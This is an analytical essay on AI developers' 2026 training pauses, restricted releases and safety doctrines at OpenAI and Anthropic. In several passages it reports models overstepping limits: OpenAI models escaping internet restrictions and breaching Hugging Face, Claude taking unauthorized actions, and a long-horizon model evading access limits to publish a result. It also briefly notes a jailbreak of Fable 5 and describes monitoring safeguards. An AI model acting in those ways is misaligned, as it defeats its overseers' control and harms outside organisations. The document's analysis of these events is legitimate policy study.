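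Anthropic says it limited access until it had safeguards. In its own tests, the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's protections failed against Claude models with safeguards. But within three days of Fable 5's launch, the government learned of a way around the model's protections, so they were incomplete even if the flaw was as narrow as Anthropic said.

A shortage of computing power could also have made a public launch impractical in the spring. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. By late 2026 its prices for Mythos 5.2 were 68% lower, at $8 and $40. The early prices are consistent with a model that was expensive to run and hard to offer to millions of people, but they could equally reflect what large security teams were willing to pay.

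A shortage of computing power cannot explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos after June, because Anthropic was already supplying the computing for Fable, the public version, which runs on the same underlying model. Anthropic continued to vet users of the full cyber abilities after OpenAI had matched them on some tests and Z.ai had given away a model that came close. That counts against the prediction that competition makes a developer drop its restraint. However, Anthropic gave up fairly little business by keeping the restriction, because most customers could buy Fable for everything else.

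In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list, including the Mythos delay, came at substantial cost. He adds that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic's decision. He does not say which cases. If Mythos was one of them, the delay would still show how rivals behave when a leader's best model is off the market, but it would be weaker evidence that a company will choose to give up a lead.

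## Slowed and paused training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic put off training its next model from November until at least January. A company that stops training goes without a new model even for internal use, whereas Anthropic's staff could still work with its Mythos models while the company kept them from the public.

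Pausing training sets a developer back more than it once did because companies now use each model to help build the next. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up calculations on their chips. A model that finishes training six weeks late also starts helping with its successor six weeks late, so one training delay can push back several models, while delaying a public launch does not.

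A pause can also delay a model by less time than the pause lasts, because research continues. If a company postpones a 100-day training run by 42 days, and its researchers use that time to find a method that shortens the run to 90 days, the model is finished 32 days late instead of 42.

### OpenAI's two stops

In July and September, OpenAI models in testing or training got around limits on their internet access, and in July they broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and several other services.

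After the July breach, OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the tasks one by one and restarted those that met new security rules. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on its largest planned run.

The slowdown had another cause besides the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety policy. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant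 number of Astra tasks were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. During that time, the pause slowed capabilities research more than safety research.

The September stop was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI also abandoned the model that had escaped on 20 September and planned a new run with better alignment training. Unlike a pause, abandoning a model permanently loses the training already done, which is little in the first week of a run but may be months of computing if the model is nearly finished.

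OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training had restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about a month after the pause began, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

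No regulator ordered either stop, so both count as unilateral restraint. OpenAI also had strong selfish reasons to stop. The July breach had already led to a Senate investigation, and another one could have brought lawsuits or a government order like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June. OpenAI's decision therefore shows that it takes breaches seriously, but not that it would stop training because of a danger that had not yet materialized.

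The end of OpenAI's September pause is modest evidence against the race models, because the company had a specific problem to fix. It resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether competitors' progress led it to accept a quicker fix than it otherwise would have.

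### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision is a better test of voluntary caution. Amodei said on 30 November that the company was acting in advance, and that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay of at least six weeks was "primarily" to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

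This claim does not rule out that earlier incidents influenced the November decision, even if nothing new went wrong that month. Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations' systems earlier in the year, and the company had paused some training in the summer after Claude took unauthorized actions. The word "primarily" also allows for other reasons.

One of those reasons was political. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believed in the principles it wanted Congress to put into law. A company asking for legal limits on AI development is more persuasive if it has already slowed its own. Anthropic therefore expected some political benefit from the delay, though that does not make the delay insincere.

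Better security for the weights also has competitive value, because theft can wipe out a lead, as it did in the Intelligence Rising games. If Anthropic had trained a stronger model in November and a rival had stolen it, Anthropic would have paid for the training and lost the advantage. Some of the six weeks may therefore protect Anthropic's lead rather than reduce it.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting rule as an experiment. After it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz. The rule does not cover safety research, so safety researchers can get a two-week head start with each new model. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

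Research can continue during the wait because staff can keep using the previous model. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, the rule would apply for 56 days. During those days, the company would lose only the extra help the new model would give over the old one. That loss is small when models mostly write routine code, but could be very large if they come to do most of the research themselves.

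| When in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks in July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | July breach, Astra's cyber skills, rapid progress | 18 August, afterwards |
| Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same | 18 August |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Astra work below the new security standard | Possible "Critical" cyber skills | 7 August |
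| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | September escape | By 26 September |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security of weights, alignment | 30 November |

### Looking for the competitive cost

On 14 September, six days before OpenAI's second stop, Altman said that shifting the company's focus to safety would involve a trade-off. He thought it was worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had hurt its competitive position.

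A Chinese news report, 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), translates OpenAI's passage about the pause. OpenAI gives the pause as an example of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to the same standards. The passage does not quantify any losses from the pause or identify any lost customers, staff or technical lead.

Lost sales are an unlikely explanation. Fortune noted that work on customer products continued during the first pause, and in September OpenAI was turning away subscribers because it lacked computing capacity. Faster training would not have helped it serve them.

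The loss is more likely to be in research, but OpenAI's own measure of progress shows no obvious sign of it. In late November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a score that the company uses internally to track its models, on which lower is better. 新智元 reports that the score fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, and that by the end of 2025 it had fallen by less than 0.10 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 0.76, and an unreleased model 0.73. 新智元 calls the score perplexity, but ordinary perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so OpenAI must have converted it to another scale.

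These figures imply that the score fell by at least 0.16 in about 47 weeks, despite both pauses. How far it would have fallen without them is unknown, but a rough calculation suggests that the effect would be hard to see. The score fell by an average of about 0.0034 a week over the year. Losing 11 days of progress completely would leave it about 0.005 higher, and losing the two weeks in summer as well would leave it about 0.012 higher. A difference of about 0.01 is barely visible in scores with two decimal places, and it is an upper estimate because OpenAI did not stop all its research.

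The safeguards OpenAI introduced could slow it more than the pauses did. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored (inference is the running of a trained or partly trained model). With a fixed number of chips, the company could then do only 100/120, or 83%, as much monitored inference as before, equivalent to losing nearly nine weeks of it a year. OpenAI can buy more chips, and not all training involves inference, so the real delay would be shorter. But a rival without such monitoring would avoid this slowdown every week, whereas it could benefit from an 11-day pause only once.

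OpenAI's claim of a real cost is therefore plausible. But if most of that cost comes from permanent safeguards, the September pause is a poor example of it.

### What rivals could do in the time

The timing of OpenAI's announcements gave competitors little opportunity to respond. OpenAI disclosed the summer pause in reinforcement learning only after it had ended, and the September stop was public for less than a week before training restarted. Competitors might have believed for three more weeks that OpenAI was still paused, so a company that sped up in mid-October to take advantage would have been reacting to a pause that was already over.

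OpenAI's secrecy also made it harder for competitors to match its restraint, because they could not see the summer pause while it lasted or check when the September one had ended. Anthropic's delay is the only one of the three that competitors learned about more than a month before it ended.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, was also pausing some training in late summer, so that period is a poor test of what happens when one company stops alone.

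Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause. Of the launches by other competitors during the summer slowdown, this one has the best-documented date. Z.ai had almost certainly begun training the model before the July breach, and it aimed its marketing at Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos.

Meta was also releasing products, and by late September it had a shopping agent, a program that buys things on a user's behalf. TechSpot noted that Amazon was blocking it. Meta was competing for consumers, and OpenAI's training pause did not take any shopping product away from them.

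Any frontier model that Google, xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer released in October or November was almost certainly in training well before OpenAI stopped on 20 September. Whether a company hurried the launch after that date could be judged only against its earlier schedule, and even then an unrelated delay, such as a chip shortage, could hide the change.

Existing measurements of the companies' relative positions are too imprecise to show whether rivals gained an advantage. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5.5's cyber skills spans four months, about ten times the length of the September pause. Even if every competitor had gained the full 11 days on OpenAI, Epoch's index would probably not have shown it.

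Theory also gives little reason to expect a large effect. In Gan's simplified model of a leader that halts, a follower needs at least as long as the original lead to catch up. A company two months ahead would therefore still be in front after a stop of 11 days, or even six weeks. The risk is greater when companies are nearly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were late in the year, because even a short stop can decide which of them releases the better model first. But new models come out every few months, so losing first place for a season is only a small part of the loss described in the race models.

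It is too early to judge whether rivals exploited Anthropic's delay. By early December only days had passed since the announcement, and pretraining was not due to start before January. Competitors that responded by starting larger runs would not finish them until well into 2027.

### Are short delays worth making?

Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might develop and how different policies would slow it. He and his colleagues estimated the effect of Anthropic's steps. In their model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, although they think the true figure is slightly higher.

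The waiting rule has a larger effect because it applies to each successive model. They estimate that if Anthropic followed it throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office and professional work about four weeks later.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
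|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait is also based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which would be hard to enforce. The estimates are still useful for comparing the measures, since a recurring two-week rule has several times the effect of a single six-week delay.

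Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and values it as practice for longer ones, but he objects that such small steps are far too short for the problem. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

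Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely if they make the right choices. He wants to coordinate with China on safety, but also to limit US technology exports there. The main disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. A company can do much of it within its existing lead if it takes months, but neither a 14-day nor a 90-day rule will provide enough time if it takes a decade.

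Other opponents of delay think even a short one helps China. In September, a few days after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Condon reports that he attributed calls for a slowdown to people who wanted to stop American progress because the country was "leading China by a lot". Yet he and Xi had agreed at their meeting to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

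The objection is a serious one against a long slowdown by every US company. If a 60- to 90-day wait delayed every US developer by as much as five months and left Chinese developers unaffected, it could erase most of the six- to seven-month lead that Barry found in cyber skills. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. Chinese companies that learn from US models would probably also slow down somewhat.

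This argument is much weaker against one company's short pause. The US lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it, and OpenAI and Google could keep training while Anthropic waited. Even if Anthropic were the only US developer that mattered, and a six-week delay set it back a full six weeks, the US would lose about a fifth of a lead of that size. On Lifland's estimate, it would lose only a few days. Time spent protecting weights from theft could also widen the gap with China, since a stolen model would give China months of work at once.

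Counting days of lost progress also leaves out why OpenAI stopped, which was the danger from models still in training. Most models of an AI race instead place the danger in the powerful system that the winner deploys. When the danger comes from training, each company adds its own share, and stopping an unsafe run removes that share whether or not anyone else stops. By this standard, a pause that closes a serious security gap is worthwhile even if it lasts only 11 days and delays superhuman AI by less than a day. A six-month pause would not be worthwhile if it left the gap open.

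Acting alone also has a legal advantage. A company that sets its own training schedule needs no agreement with a competitor, whereas Altman's public support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. But the company can also change its schedule whenever it likes. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, and the rule will be harder to keep when a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic's newest one is still waiting.

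## What OpenAI concluded: iterative deployment

By the time OpenAI paused training in 2026, it had spent six years building a case against holding models back. Its doctrine, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive models early so that the company and society can learn from their use. In models of AI races, a developer gains safety by going slower. If OpenAI is right, a developer that withholds a model can lose safety knowledge as well as sales, which makes unilateral restraint less attractive even when no rival exploits it.

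### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to the model on OpenAI's servers and received text back, so the weights stayed with the company. OpenAI (2020) explained that sales would help pay for its research and that few organizations could run such large models themselves. It could also cut off customers who misused the API.

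At first OpenAI gave API access only to approved customers and reviewed the applications they built before they went live. Reviewers asked, among other things, how open-ended an application was. They worried more about a tool that let anyone generate unlimited text from any prompt than about one in which a person checked the output. OpenAI also gave access to a very limited number of academic researchers, out of tens of thousands who applied. Critics of the GPT-2 decision had complained that withholding a model shuts out the people who might study its dangers, and the API only partly addressed that complaint.

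The API let OpenAI be cautious while giving up much less revenue. The company could now earn money from a model, monitor how people used it and still cut off their access. Safety and revenue both favored this arrangement, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the doctrine of iterative deployment.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Miles Brundage et al., 2022) reported that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common. OpenAI's rules and detection systems had focused on political disinformation and malicious code, but users also tried to promote dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

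As an early precaution, OpenAI limited the length of the model's output because past propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the bigger danger.

Brundage and his colleagues also reported that safety work could help sales, since developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that had begun as alignment research. But they warned that more powerful systems would often take longer to test, at the expense of immediate profit. They did not recommend their approach to every developer, and noted that some models would benefit more than others from study before release.

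OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment when it launched the chatbot in November 2022. Reporters later learned that fear of a rival's chatbot had probably hurried the launch. Both explanations can be true, because the doctrine favors early release and sets no minimum period of testing, so an outsider can't easily distinguish a launch that follows the doctrine from one rushed by competition.

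### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI traced the doctrine's history in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by practicing on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

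*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a post on the blog TheZvi, quotes a harsher alternative wording that called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and many security experts had thanked the company. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worried that the new account would make people who urge caution prove that danger is imminent, while the company would "just keep shipping".

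The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he criticized the belief that AI will not matter much until it suddenly matters enormously. He saw growing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". That August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* predicted that the problems of large models would grow over time. None of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcements that year gave a coming leap in AI as a reason for withholding the model.

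The GPT-2 release was partly practice, as OpenAI's 2025 account says, since OpenAI hoped from the start that it would serve as a case study. But practice also makes sense if AI advances gradually, because a developer that expects each model to be somewhat more dangerous than the last has good reason to rehearse on a fairly harmless one.

These documents show only what the company and its policy staff said, and OpenAI's top executives may have privately expected a leap. But the 2025 statement cites no evidence from the time that this belief shaped the decision.

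Brundage, by contrast, overstates the continuity when he calls the release wholly consistent with the later doctrine. OpenAI did not adopt staged release until three months after it announced GPT-2, and the API differed from that release in ways that matter for safety.

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | GPT-3 through the API |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI expanded in steps | The size of the published model | The number of users and permitted uses |
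| Whether it could withdraw access | No | Yes |
| Main evidence about misuse | Partners' studies and watching public discussion | Customers' actual use |
| Direct revenue from the model | None | Yes |

The dispute affects what later developers take from the case. GPT-2 is a poor precedent for holding a model back if OpenAI's caution rested on a mistaken theory, but if the caution was a reasonable response to uncertainty, the absence of visible harm afterwards does not discredit it. OpenAI has been more cautious than Brundage feared, since it still limited voice cloning to eligible customers at the end of 2025.

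Neither side says that rivals exploited the GPT-2 delay. OpenAI turned against that kind of caution because of what it had learned from customers and a theory about how AI progresses, so its change of mind is not evidence that it had lost a competitive lead through restraint.

### What Clark learned

Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, revisited the GPT-2 decision five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse the team had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better models that came far later. The harm so far also seemed smaller than he had expected. The most disruptive use was mass-producing poor text to make money online, which the team had not listed.

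Clark thinks the team went wrong by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups have as much skill and money as OpenAI, and abuse spread only when simple products such as ChatGPT let almost anyone use the technology. He also regrets that OpenAI made claims it had not tested. For example, it had studied fake news articles but had not run an experiment on impersonating people online.

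His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI was preparing for a sudden leap. He recalls that the team had already seen performance improve with model size, so it expected further scaling to produce more capable successors to GPT-2. The team predicted the direction of progress quite well but misjudged how soon the harms would come and how bad they would be.

Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 backfired, because researchers who disliked the break with normal practice built copies to prove OpenAI wrong. He thinks an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies. He is probably right about the number, and the Brown students' objections to the policy fit his explanation. But the risk of misuse depends on when the public first gets a capable model, however many groups later rebuild it, and an ordinary release would have given everyone the full model in February 2019, six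 months before the students published theirs.

His point about cost is stronger. Training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and, by his rough estimate, $250 five years later. No developer can keep a technology scarce for long when its price drops that fast. Withholding it can still gain time, which is all OpenAI had hoped for in 2019.

### The premises and their weak points

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, makes the fullest case for iterative deployment. It argues that people and institutions need direct experience of AI while the stakes are still fairly low, and that deploying weaker systems first reduces the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. The argument depends on three premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

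**Real use reveals harms that tests miss.** The misuse of GPT-3 is good evidence for this, and OpenAI found further evidence in 2026 when it let staff use a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviewed whole sequences of actions. When it replayed earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. It then restored limited access.

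The same model also made a mistake that its developer could not undo. During an internal evaluation, it got around limits on outside access and posted a research result to a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cited the result.

The leaked result was only a better way to train a small language model. If it had been instructions for a weapon, closing the entry would have come just as late. Learning from use works when the first failures are small and the developer can stop them from spreading. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, similarly told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful behavior before developers have dealt with it.

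**Society adapts to AI through contact with it.** The US quickly banned AI-generated voices in robocalls after the fake Biden calls, which supports this premise, although the ban came too late for the voters who had received the calls.

But a release also spurs rivals, as ChatGPT's launch spurred Google to rush out Bard. Society's time to adapt runs from its first contact with a technology to the arrival of a dangerous version, so an early release adds time only if it brings first contact forward by more than it brings the dangerous version forward. Suppose ChatGPT came out 104 days sooner than OpenAI would otherwise have launched a chatbot. Society gained 44 days if the race that followed brought dangerous systems forward by 60 days, but lost about two and a half months if it brought them forward by six months. Nobody has measured how much the launch sped up dangerous systems, so whether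 it left society with more time or less is unknown.

In the 2023 statement, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that could one day lead it to change its plans significantly. It did not say how it would measure this or who would decide whether to change course. It released GPT-4 the following month, so it evidently did not think such a change was needed yet.

**Small steps avoid a shock.** OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that computers had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to seem human, and that daily life had mostly carried on. People had expected that milestone for decades, and the fact that it caused little disruption suggests that they can absorb a large change when it comes in stages.

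However, a small technical step can surprise people. ChatGPT ran on a model from a series that had finished training in early 2022, and software developers could already use the closely related InstructGPT. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. If OpenAI's staff could not foresee the reaction, they are unlikely to know in advance which releases are small steps.

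Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. The gaps between releases also grow when a company withholds a new generation of models. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The public learned what the model could do but could not use it, and anyone planning around the released models would have underestimated what the most advanced ones could do.

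### The debate over internal-only models

Employees at the companies now disagree about how to handle that gap. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and reserve them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether.

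The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report is weak evidence of how widely staff share these fears. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models carried out the breach of Hugging Face in July, which supports Anthropic's last point.

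OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said in September that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, and that this must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). He has also written that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI once relied on gradual release to give society time to keep pace, and its *Built for broad benefit* now supports coordinated slowdowns when society and safety work need that time.

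Internal-only use would not strictly violate the doctrine. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI allowed for models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and said it might limit them to trusted users or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. According to Mills, some people at the companies now favor much the same arrangement, in which the strongest models stay internal and the public gets products built with their help. OpenAI wrote its provision as an exception. If the exception came to cover every new frontier model, iterative deployment would describe only how the company releases its weaker models.

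Some of the learning could continue inside the company. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's misbehavior through staff use, and described the episode as support for iterative deployment. But internal use is a poor way to discover misuse, because employees are unlikely to try selling fake medicines through the company's own model. The public would also have no direct contact with the strongest systems, and releasing one later would bring the large jump in capability that iterative deployment was meant to prevent.

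Withholding a model from release also does little to slow the race if the company uses it for research. OpenAI expects that AI systems may be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028. A withheld model could then speed up the development of its successors more than a public launch would, and rivals and regulators would have to rely on the company's own account of how capable the model was.

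## What Anthropic concluded: the race to the top

Anthropic competes at the frontier mainly because it hopes to influence other developers. Under its race-to-the-top doctrine, a leading company adopts a safe practice, shows that it is workable, and so induces rivals to copy it. If the doctrine is right, rivals will sometimes match a developer's restraint instead of exploiting it.

Amodei restated the doctrine in November 2026. He wrote that competitors can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the whole industry. He also rejected a common misreading, that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

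### How a practice is supposed to spread

Amodei's most specific evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, which he calls X, and becomes known for it. An engineer with several job offers chooses Anthropic partly because of X. Amodei then asks the engineer to tell the other companies that X was the reason for choosing Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

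In Askell and colleagues' model, lost recruits would reduce what a company gains by cutting corners while its competitor is careful. Whether that loss is enough to make a rival adopt X depends on what X costs. Suppose X costs the rival $10 million a year, and the rival values each lost recruit at $2 million. It should adopt X if it would otherwise lose more than five recruits a year. If X is a training delay that costs $500 million, it should adopt X only if it would otherwise lose more than 250 recruits. Cheap practices should therefore spread much more easily than long delays.

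Amodei's essay doesn't say what X was in any real case or which companies changed. He gave an example in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. People joined Anthropic to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and other companies then built their own interpretability teams. But Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who leads this research, had worked on it at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so at most Anthropic can claim that it revived its rivals' interest. Companies can also do interpretability research without holding back a model.

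Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but doubts that candidates' praise for X is always honest. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X, and a rival that hears this praise may overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

### The case for staying in front

Amodei admits that the doctrine involves a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. In October he called this influence "hugely more effective" at the frontier. In a footnote to the November essay, he added that it still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

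A company that gives up its lead to be careful also gives up some of its influence, so the race-to-the-top doctrine provides an argument against any precaution that would make Anthropic lose its position. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes seeing this from inside the company. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing. He became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

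One of his examples is zero data retention, under which an AI company keeps no copy of what a business customer sends it. Anthropic decided to end this arrangement but then reversed its decision, and Zarkesh attributes the reversal to competitive pressure. A company without those records is less likely to discover misuse afterwards. If he is right about the cause, this is a small case of a developer giving up a precaution because of its rivals, as race models predict.

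He also credits Anthropic with "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including the pretraining delay and a decision to move a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. So the limit is not absolute, but Anthropic made these sacrifices when it was at or near the front, and nobody knows whether it would make them if it were in third place.

### Whether the 2022 delay taught the doctrine

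Amodei says the theory behind the race to the top led to Anthropic's founding in 2021. If so, it was not a lesson from withholding the first Claude in 2022. Statements from the time only partly support his account. Anthropic was using the phrase publicly by September 2023, when it announced its first safety framework and hoped that wide adoption would create a "race to the top". The wish to set an example may well be older than the phrase.

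Anthropic's insistence on being in front seems to have come later. In the early years, Amodei spoke of working on models reasonably close to the state of the art and of not racing ahead. In October 2026 he said he had "learned repeatedly" the importance of being at the frontier. Zarkesh likewise says that Anthropic first doubted whether it should work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. He was not there for the first stages, so that part of his account is second-hand.

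No dated statement shows that the 2022 delay caused the change. Anthropic may have learned from losing the consumer market to ChatGPT that a company behind the leader has little influence, but it would have moved forward anyway because it needed to raise money.

The 2022 delay was also a poor test of the race-to-the-top doctrine because Anthropic kept its chatbot secret. Recruits could not cite the decision to rival companies, and journalists could not ask OpenAI why it was not doing the same.

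### Who copied Anthropic's safety framework

The best-known possible example of rivals copying Anthropic is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea.

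| Developer | First framework | What it promised at first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | To pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | To release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any rated "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | To test for critical capabilities, with the framework fully in use by early 2025 and many safeguards still to be settled |
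| Meta | February 2025 | To withhold high-risk models and stop work on critical-risk ones, covering only cyber, chemical and biological threats |
| xAI | February 2025 | A draft for future models, with a revision to follow |

OpenAI's framework is the strongest evidence of copying. It came three months after Anthropic's, had a similar structure and included real conditions for stopping. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI had another reason to write one that autumn.

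Governments probably account for more of the later adoption. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul meeting began. Meta published its own a week before the Paris meeting, and xAI published a draft on the day the meeting opened. Unlike recruits' preferences, a public deadline explains why companies would publish in the same few days.

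California then turned the practice into law. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely lets them decide how strict it is. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing the law and argued for a stronger version. Anthropic's example still mattered, because lawmakers can more easily require something that a successful company already does. But this route is slower and more political than the recruiting mechanism.

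The practice of having a written safety policy spread most reliably among developers. Anthropic's commitment to pause even if nobody else did, the promise with the clearest competitive disadvantage, spread much less, and Anthropic has since removed it.

CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company's strategy is deeply flawed, but acknowledges that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

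### Embedded evaluators

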